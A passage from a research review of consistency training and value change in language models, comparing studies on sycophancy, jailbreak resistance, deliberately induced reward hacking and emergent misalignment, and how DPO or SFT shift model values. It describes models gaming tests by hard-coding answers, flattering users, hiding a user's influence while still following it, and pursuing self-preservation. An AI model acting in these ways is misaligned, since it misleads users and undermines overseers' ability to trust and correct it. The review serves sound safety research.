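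| Training | Wrong suggestions avoided | MMLU accuracy | Successful jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Stale answers | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |

BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Those requests were chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. On sycophancy, Gemini had little room to improve, and ACT's gain was within the margin of error. The Gemma models started lower. BCT made them avoid wrong suggestions 10 to 13 percentage points more often, and ACT 11 to 15 points more often.

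Evidence is mixed on whether stale answers, meaning those from older models, harm the model trained on them. Training Gemini on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers lowered its MMLU score by 24 points, so it damaged abilities unrelated to sycophancy. But in the jailbreak experiment, the model trained on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers responded to more harmless requests than the BCT model did. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more recent than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so stale answers may do serious damage only when they come from a far weaker model.

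For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when they were put inside a jailbreak prompt, so they had decided in advance that training would preserve refusal. They warn that if the model's responses to the direct requests aren't good, the same method could train it to be consistently unsafe.

Some of BCT's side effects may come from fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had the model answer the wrapped prompt itself during training. A frozen copy of the original model then scored each token of that answer as if the answer were a reply to the clean prompt. Averaged over three models, the sycophancy rate was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after BCT-style fine-tuning and 8.1% after the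 new method. The new method also largely avoided losses of ability such as a 28-point drop on a set of maths problems.

### Correct hints lose influence too

In the sycophancy tests above, the user always suggests a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every suggestion would do well, even though users are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct suggestions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two newer methods. One matches the network's attention patterns. The other, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

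Before training, when the models faced questions they got wrong unaided, they adopted the user's suggestion more than half the time, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. After training, they adopted both right and wrong suggestions far less often. The drop for right suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

BCT's targets help explain this. In 239 of the 1,213 training questions, the suggestion was correct, but BCT still trained Gemma to give its unaided answer. That answer was wrong in 144 of the 239 cases, so BCT taught Gemma to reject a correct suggestion and keep its mistake. Gupta and colleagues also tried targets that depended on whether the suggestion was right, but these mostly weakened the whole effect.

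The tendency to follow suggestions also partly survived. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and the attention method reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. Earlier work had traced this tendency to a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. After training, resetting those heads to their activity on the clean prompt still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads. Training had therefore weakened this mechanism without removing it.

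BCT and ACT may also change whether a model discloses a user's influence on its answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) points out that an answer to a clean prompt never mentions the user's suggestion. A model trained to reproduce such answers may learn to stop mentioning the suggestion while still following it. Rate matching avoids rewarding this because it compares only how often the model chooses the suggested answer.

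Consistency training can remove useful behaviour along with harmful behaviour in other settings too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) introduces the attention method and another that matches activity in a different part of each layer. According to the accompanying post, *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, BCT worked well against attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer or use examples to draw the model into a persona. Methods that match internal activity either failed against these attacks or also suppressed harmless behaviour.

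### Consistency training on flawed models

Most of these experiments began with models that usually behaved well on clean prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani instead began with models that they had deliberately given a flaw. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four flaws:

- Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. The models learned it from about 1,000 examples, such as code that hard-codes the answers to its tests.
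- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad example, in this case risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut. The models learned from restaurant reviews in which every mention of "ambiance" went with a positive rating.
- Sycophancy came from about 20 maths problems in which the user's answer was correct and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too.

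Each flawed model then went through one of seven kinds of consistency training. In five, the model wrote pseudo-labels for new prompts and was fine-tuned on them; the other two were BCT and ACT. Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their tables add up to 682, apparently because the total counts only 80 runs for BCT and ACT combined, although each had 80.

The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often each flaw appeared for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control in which the model trained on its most likely answer, generated one token at a time.

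| Method | Source of the training target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | Most probable of three sampled answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | Best of three differently generated answers, according to a separate ranking model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View | Answers that stay the same in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
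| Self-Refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | One answer, with the model's own score attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | Answer to the clean prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | Activations on the clean prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Greedy self-training | The model's single most likely answer | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

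The paper's main text reports smaller drops in reward hacking than the table does, at 21.5 points for Diverse-Decoding and 9.9 points for Self-Refinement. Judging by the run counts, these averages seem to include the 70B models, which the table leaves out.

Individual runs varied a lot around the averages, so Africa and Mani mainly report how often each flaw became rarer. Emergent misalignment became rarer in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlations in 50% and sycophancy in only 25%. This measure somewhat exaggerates how much sycophancy grew, because a run with no change counts the same as an increase. Sycophancy started at 78% on average, so some models may already have been close to 100%. The rise under BCT also wasn't statistically significant, since sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs, compared with only 2 of 20 under ACT.

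The largest reductions, from BCT and ACT, may partly reflect damage to the models. After this training, the models averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that can no longer write working code may also be unable to cheat on a coding test. The paper's MMLU averages are inconsistent, so it's hard to tell how severe the damage was, but the 55-point fall in reward hacking is only weak evidence that ACT made the models more honest.

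Behaviour unrelated to the induced flaws also changed. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Higher scores mean more harmful answers, although one passage in the appendix describes the rise as an improvement.

### When choosing the best answer strengthens a flaw

Several of these methods generate a few answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a proposition about what this does to the training data. Let

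$$\eta(s) = P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

be the chance that an answer with score $s$ is flawed. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the best of $k$ independent answers is at least as likely to be flawed as a random one, and increasing $k$ can only make this worse. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, selection can only help.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are flawed and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three. If flawed answers always score higher, the chosen answer is sound only when all three are sound, so it is flawed 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of the time. If flawed answers always score lower, the chosen answer is flawed only when all three are, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If the score is unrelated to the flaw, the rate stays at 30%.

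*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reaches a similar result for training on human preferences. Whether sycophancy grows depends on whether answers that endorse the user's belief tend to earn a higher reward than answers that don't.

In Africa and Mani's experiments, the score usually had little to do with whether an answer was flawed. They sorted answers into ten groups by score, and the share of flawed answers mostly varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. A model trained to cheat can write a cheating answer as fluently as an honest one, so the probability of the words does little to distinguish the two.

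In one case, the flaw rate ranged from 47% to 56%. If it rose steadily with the score, the highest-scoring of three answers would on average be three-quarters of the way up the range, with a flaw rate of about 54%, only about 2 points above the average for all answers. An effect of this size can't explain changes of 10 or 20 points.

On Llama 3.1 8B, training on a single answer without selection cut reward hacking by 15 to 22 points, depending on the method, compared with only 7 to 10 points with 16 candidates.

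The greedy self-training control, which fine-tunes the model on its own text without any scoring, filtering or comparison, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points. Self-Confidence, Multi-View and Self-Rewarding each reduced it by less, so fine-tuning on the model's own text could explain their whole effect, but not why Diverse-Decoding did so much better.

Gupta and colleagues ran a comparable control, training models on BCT's targets without the user's suggestions. This produced two-thirds of BCT's reduction in how often Gemma followed wrong suggestions, but it made Llama follow them more. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can therefore change its behaviour considerably, in either direction, even when the training doesn't reward consistency.

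Africa and Mani attribute most of the suppression to a shift in the distribution of the training text, but acknowledge that they lack a full causal account. The induced flaws may simply have been so recent and shallow that almost any further training removed them. One of their experiments gives this idea some support. When they replaced half of the pseudo-labels with answers from an original 8B model, the fall in reward hacking grew from 19.5 to 39.0 points. But answers from a stronger 70B model shrank the fall from 24.9 to 2.4 points. The figures are also doubtful, because the paper gives a starting rate of 22.8%, which can't fall by 39 points.

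Sycophancy needs a different explanation, because greedy self-training barely changed it while four of the five label-generation methods increased it. Africa and Mani attribute the increase to scoring and selection, but their score curves for sycophancy were nearly flat. The two label-generation methods with the largest increases, Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding, also don't choose between answers. In Self-Refinement, the model improves its own draft, and a sycophantic model may do so by agreeing more warmly. The statistical evidence is weak too, since only Multi-View differed significantly from the control when Africa and Mani matched runs by model and random seed.

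The pattern was similar when Africa and Mani had a separately trained reward model pick the best answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points. Reward hacking fell by 6.2 points on average.

### Why BCT reduced sycophancy in one study but not the other

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT made most models less sycophantic, while Africa and Mani found the opposite. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the answers being copied. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly good. Africa and Mani used models that were already sycophantic, so even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic.

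Suppose a model gives bad answers to 40% of prompts that include a user's wrong suggestion (wrapped prompts), but to only 10% of the same prompts without the suggestion (clean prompts). If training made the model copy its clean answers perfectly, its rate of bad answers on wrapped prompts would fall to 10%. If 80% of its clean answers were bad, the same training would raise that rate to 80%.

This explains the contrast in general terms, but it doesn't fully explain the increases. Sycophancy started at 78% on average in Africa and Mani's models, so copying alone could add 18.8 points only if almost every clean answer were sycophantic. Yet in their published example, the clean prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no suggested answer for the model to agree with. If the model correctly answered 7, BCT would train it to say 7 to a user who suggested 14.

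The studies also used different kinds of prompt pairs. In Irpan and colleagues' examples, the wrapped prompt contains the clean question word for word. Africa and Mani's sycophancy example completely rewords the user's question, so ACT has very little shared text to match. The lack of shared text could have contributed to the damage that the MMLU scores suggest, and some of the increase in sycophancy may be a side effect of that damage.

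A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B avoids this problem because it uses only the five label-generation methods. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base model but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned one. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both.

Africa and Mani conclude that training on human feedback protects a model from this effect, which fits the idea that consistency training spreads whatever the model already does. The instruction-tuned model may have retained better tendencies despite the induced flaw. It may also have been so sycophantic after the first stage of training that it could not get worse, and the paper doesn't give separate starting rates that would rule this out. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards, which makes sense under either explanation.

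### Do stable behaviours grow and brittle ones shrink?

Africa and Mani propose as a general rule that consistency training strengthens behaviours that stay the same when the prompt or sampling method changes, and weakens those that don't. For example, agreeing with the user works in almost any conversation, but a reward hack has to fit a particular test. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, majority voting amplified uniform refusals more than varied harmful answers, which offers some independent support for the rule.

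Their evidence for the rule is indirect. They used KL divergence to compare the pseudo-labels that an 8B and a 70B model produced for the same prompts. The two models differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. But a difference between two models doesn't show that either model's behaviour is unstable. The gap could also come from the kinds of text the tasks call for. Two honest programmers might write very different code for the same problem, while honest replies to a question about a greatest common divisor would look much alike.

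The other two flaws fit the rule less well. Africa and Mani describe emergent misalignment as coherent, broad misbehaviour, but they count it among the brittle flaws, and it shrank. The restaurant shortcut is very stable, since the model only has to notice one word. By the rule, it should have grown, but it showed no systematic change under label generation.

Results from the 70B models complicate the rule further. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make reward hacking a stable behaviour at that scale. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and didn't measure stability separately, and the rule can't be tested if any behaviour that grows counts as stable.

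A fair test would measure a behaviour's stability before training. Researchers could count how often the model shows the behaviour across many samples and wordings, then predict whether consistency training will strengthen it. They would need to change the prompt in the same ways the training does, because a behaviour can be stable under some changes and not others. For example, the habit of following users' suggestions exists from pretraining onwards and appears with many kinds of hint, but it disappears when the suggestion is removed. BCT compares prompts with and without the suggestion, so the rule correctly predicts that it will weaken the habit in an ordinary model.

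Such a test should also include behaviours that nobody induced. About 20 maths problems were enough to make Africa and Mani's models sycophantic, and a flaw learned that quickly may be much easier to strengthen or remove than a value learned over months of pretraining.

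## Observations of values across training stages and in deployed models

We can say that training overwrote a model's original values only if we know which version of the model was the original. Pretraining, SFT and preference optimisation each produce a different model, and researchers have begun to measure values after each stage.

### How fine-tuning moves a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed the base models of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion) through SFT and preference optimisation. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic.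 Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

SFT moved these stances quickly, even though people use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions. The direction depended on the dataset. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. These shifts matched the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

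Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular sets of human and AI preferences, using DPO, its variant SimPO, and PPO, which is reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. They conclude that this stage changed values little or not at all, but their figures are less clear-cut. SimPO raised support by 27 points on climate change and 18 points on immigration, both more than Alpaca's 15.

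Preference optimisation may have had little effect because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style. To test this, the researchers generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. On immigration, PPO changed the smaller Llama's support by at most two points, whichever side it rewarded. DPO raised support by 53 points when support was preferred. When opposition was preferred, DPO shifted the model towards it but didn't make it the main stance. The same preferences can therefore preserve or change a model's opinions depending on the algorithm, so two developers who apply the same consistency rule with different algorithms could overwrite their models' opinions to very different degrees.

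In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well each algorithm removes an existing leaning. They used SFT on survey answers to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats over Republicans ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT brought every version to an even split when Democratic answers made up 40% to 60% of the data. DPO on balanced data changed the models' leanings little, and undoing an extreme leaning with DPO required data that clearly favoured the other party. When the training included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers, some versions did not reach an even split with any mixture of data.

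A model's training history also affected how easily its final answers could be changed. Liu and colleagues compared models that all favoured Republican answers after two stages of training. One intervention, applied while the models were answering, flipped 2% of answers in models that had leaned Republican since the first stage and 10% in models that had started out neutral.

### Olmo's values at five checkpoints

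The LessWrong post *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* covers far more values in a single model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have released every training stage and dataset. Its test has 43,960 requests, each forcing an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. A judge model scored each answer on both values from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The researchers counted the higher-scoring value as the winner and ranked all 265 with a Bradley–Terry model.

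They repeated this after pretraining, after each of two rounds of SFT (called Think and Instruct), after DPO and after reinforcement learning. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical. The ranking changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during Think SFT, and least during reinforcement learning. They suggest that reinforcement learning had little effect because it rewarded only answers that a program could check, not answers that people liked. A stable ranking doesn't rule out large changes, since a preference can weaken a lot without reversing.

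Instruct SFT moved values such as age-appropriateness and care for people with trauma up the ranking, and DPO moved them down again. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a similar effect in the older OLMo 2 7B, which learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Retraining the model without the examples that the method flagged greatly reduced this compliance.

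The change in Olmo 3 may be simpler than a ranking of 265 values suggests. In the test, refusing a request is often the response that most respects a value, as it may be for intellectual property rights. A model that starts refusing less will therefore appear to care less about many values at once. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, conclude that a lower tendency to refuse explains most of the change during DPO. They could predict the changes from the DPO data without training the model, with a rank correlation of 0.741, but they think their method was probably detecting this one tendency. When they rewrote the test to avoid refusals, safety-related values still tended to move together, though less strongly.

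Differences in the training data may explain why the Olmo results seem to conflict with Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that preference optimisation rarely changes values. If Olmo's preferred answers were more compliant than the rejected ones, the model had a clear difference to learn from during DPO, as in the experiment with opposing stances. The tests also measure different things, since a model can refuse fewer dangerous requests without changing the stance it expresses on immigration.

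### Which model counts as the original?

Olmo's base model tended to comply with harmful requests. SFT taught it to refuse more of them, and DPO then made it more compliant again. DPO can therefore be described accurately as overwriting the SFT model's disposition to refuse or as partly restoring the base model's disposition to comply, depending on which model it is compared with.

Even the choice of checkpoint within a stage can reverse the conclusion about how training changed a model's values. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gave versions of Olmo 3 76 tasks and counted the answers that showed instrumental convergence, which means pursuing things that help with almost any goal, such as resources or self-preservation. The rate was 25% after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, but fell below 25% by the end of training. Comparing the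 SFT model with the step-200 checkpoint would suggest that later training strengthened this tendency, while comparing it with the final model would suggest the opposite.

These totals also understate how many answers changed. Between SFT and DPO, the number of tasks with such answers rose from 19 to 29, as 8 of the original 19 lost the behaviour and 18 others gained it. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but a study that reports only averages can't detect them.

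Some of a pretrained model's values survive a lot of later training, which is one argument for treating it as the original. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models. On a prompt for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found a matching difference in the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, and that difference persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data.

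However, a base model's values are hard to compare fairly with an SFT model's. A base model has no settled role as an assistant, so its answer may express the views of whichever author the prompt suggests. Researchers also have to prompt it differently. Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" after each question, and other studies include example answers. Part of the change researchers measure between the base and SFT models may come from the model learning to answer as an assistant.

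Some evidence also supports using the SFT model. Researchers at Google DeepMind applied only Gemini's SFT data to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the finished ones in moral dilemmas, in refusing requests and in cheating on a coding task. The researchers limit this finding to Gemini and say that it may not hold for future versions. Knowing the stage at which a trait appears doesn't necessarily reveal its cause. In a later post, the team reports that removing SFT examples with an undesirable trait often fails to remove the trait.

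The most useful baseline for consistency training is the checkpoint immediately before it, because a comparison with any earlier checkpoint includes the effects of other training. Earlier checkpoints are still useful for finding out when a lost disposition first appeared. They may also help predict the effects of consistency training, since the same training affected Africa and Mani's base and instruction-tuned models differently.

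### Values in short answers and long ones

Even at a single checkpoint, a model may not have one set of values to use as a baseline. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) compared the values in short and long answers from five families of small models, before and after alignment training. In one of their 1,360 everyday dilemmas, a woman with a terminal illness has to decide whether to announce it on social media. Announcing it fits values such as honesty and courage, while keeping it to herself fits privacy and independence.

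For the short answers, each model chose an action. Nair and Wang then estimated the model's preference for each of 301 values with TrueSkill, a method designed to rate players in team games. Each action counts as a team of values, and the values in the chosen action gain points. For the long answers, each model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

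Scores from short and long answers were only weakly correlated, and very weakly in base models. Alignment training modestly improved the correlation overall. Mistral 7B remained inconsistent, which Nair and Wang suggest may be because its developers used only instruction fine-tuning. Scores from two long formats could also disagree, especially when one had 5 arguments and the other had more. Alignment made the long formats more consistent with each other on everyday dilemmas, but not reliably on social issues such as crime and automation. A limited test of larger models, with about 70 billion parameters, found even lower correlations between short and long answers.

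Two features of the method may exaggerate the inconsistency. The models' long answers varied when Nair and Wang sampled them repeatedly, and this noise lowers any correlation. If two runs of the long test correlated at only 0.4, the two formats would correlate at only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4), even if both expressed exactly the same preferences and the short test measured them perfectly. The formats also involve different tasks. Someone might advise Emma to keep her illness private but begin with the argument for honesty because it is the one she most needs to answer. Nair and Wang told the models to order their arguments by preference, but small models may not have followed this instruction closely.

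### Values in real conversations

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported on the values that deployed models express to real users. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, with about 5,000 for each combination of three models and 20 languages. The Decoder reports that the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026.

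The list of values came from *Values in the Wild* (2025), in which Huang, Durmus and colleagues identified 3,307 values in earlier Claude conversations. Anthropic grouped these into 339 and had Claude mark each one as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together and found four main axes:

- **Deference or caution:** accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm.
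- **Warmth or rigour:** encouraging the user, or stressing accuracy.
- **Depth or brevity:** explaining in detail, or doing only what the user asked.
- **Candour or execution:** being open about uncertainty, or delivering a polished and confident result.

Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values. If the 339 values were unrelated and equally variable, any four of them would capture only about 1%. The remaining 85% includes rarer combinations of values and labelling errors, so two conversations with the same position on all four axes can still differ greatly.

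Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 and Opus 4.6 by 0.09. These differences are small. If positions on the axis roughly follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. Based on these averages, the choice of model explains only about 3% of the variation along this axis.

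The values Claude expressed also varied by language, most of all warmth and rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so these differences don't simply reflect, say, Hindi speakers asking for emotional support more often. But the adjustment can't remove every difference between users, and it relies on labels that Claude itself assigned. If Claude detects warmth more readily in some languages than in others, that could explain part of the pattern.

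### Separating coherence from other effects of training

None of these studies can show how pressure towards coherence affects a model's values. SFT changes a model's tone, refusals, format and opinions at the same time, so any of these changes could explain why Nair and Wang's aligned models were slightly more consistent. The values could also have changed for reasons unrelated to consistency. Arora, Schluter and colleagues point out in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that values are interrelated, so training a model to have one can change how it behaves on another.

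Comparisons between released models have the same problem. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), the values of GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more tightly clustered with each generation, and the clusters also moved. Growing coherence may have moved them, but the developers also changed the data, model size and training methods between generations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares checkpoints of Olmo models on a memory task and says that these comparisons are observational and don't isolate the effect of any one training objective.

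Bhatia et al. and Liu et al. had more control, but they varied the algorithm and the opinions in the data, not the reward for agreement. A direct test would train two copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts and the model's own answers, matched for length, but reward only one copy for making its answers agree. Researchers could then compare both copies with the starting checkpoint, answer by answer. Gupta et al. came fairly close to this for sycophancy with a BCT control that removed the user's suggestions from the training prompts, but the studies of values have no equivalent.

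### When should values depend on the context?

Consistency training treats differences between a model's responses to related prompts as faults, but some of these differences reflect good judgement. VentureBeat, reporting on *Values in the Wild*, notes that Claude emphasised healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice and historical accuracy when discussing historical events. Anthropic says it wants Claude to have sound values "that can be applied contextually". Conversational norms also differ between languages, so a reply that seems direct in one may seem rude in another.

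Other differences in context give no reason for a different answer. Anthropic describes two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. Because Claude tends to be warmer in Hindi, they may get different impressions of the plan's quality, even though the language they use doesn't affect its chances of success. This resembles the earlier case of the user who is proud of their essay, except that the Hindi speaker has done nothing to invite a kinder verdict and probably won't find out that the Russian speaker got a harsher one.

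Claude could tell one person gently and the other bluntly that the plan will run out of money by March, and both would learn what they needed to know. If only the Russian speaker hears about the money, the feedback differs in content as well as tone, which is much harder to defend. Anthropic's axes can't separate tone from content, because warmth includes both polite language and affirming the user's ideas.

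The rules of coherence can't settle the matter either, because they apply only after someone has decided which situations count as the same. A person who prefers coffee to tea in the morning and tea to coffee at night is inconsistent only if the drinks count as the same options at both times. If every change of circumstance creates a new option, no set of choices is inconsistent, but if none does, even a doctor who is gentle with a frightened patient and brisk with a colleague is incoherent.

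In consistency training, whoever writes the prompt pairs decides which differences between languages to remove. Suppose a developer pairs each English request with its Arabic translation and uses BCT to train the model to give its English answer to both. If the training works, the model will become more rigorous and cautious in Arabic and lose some of its warmth. Using the Arabic answers as the targets would instead make its feedback to English speakers warmer and more deferential. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much variation between languages is desirable, or what variation speakers of those languages want.
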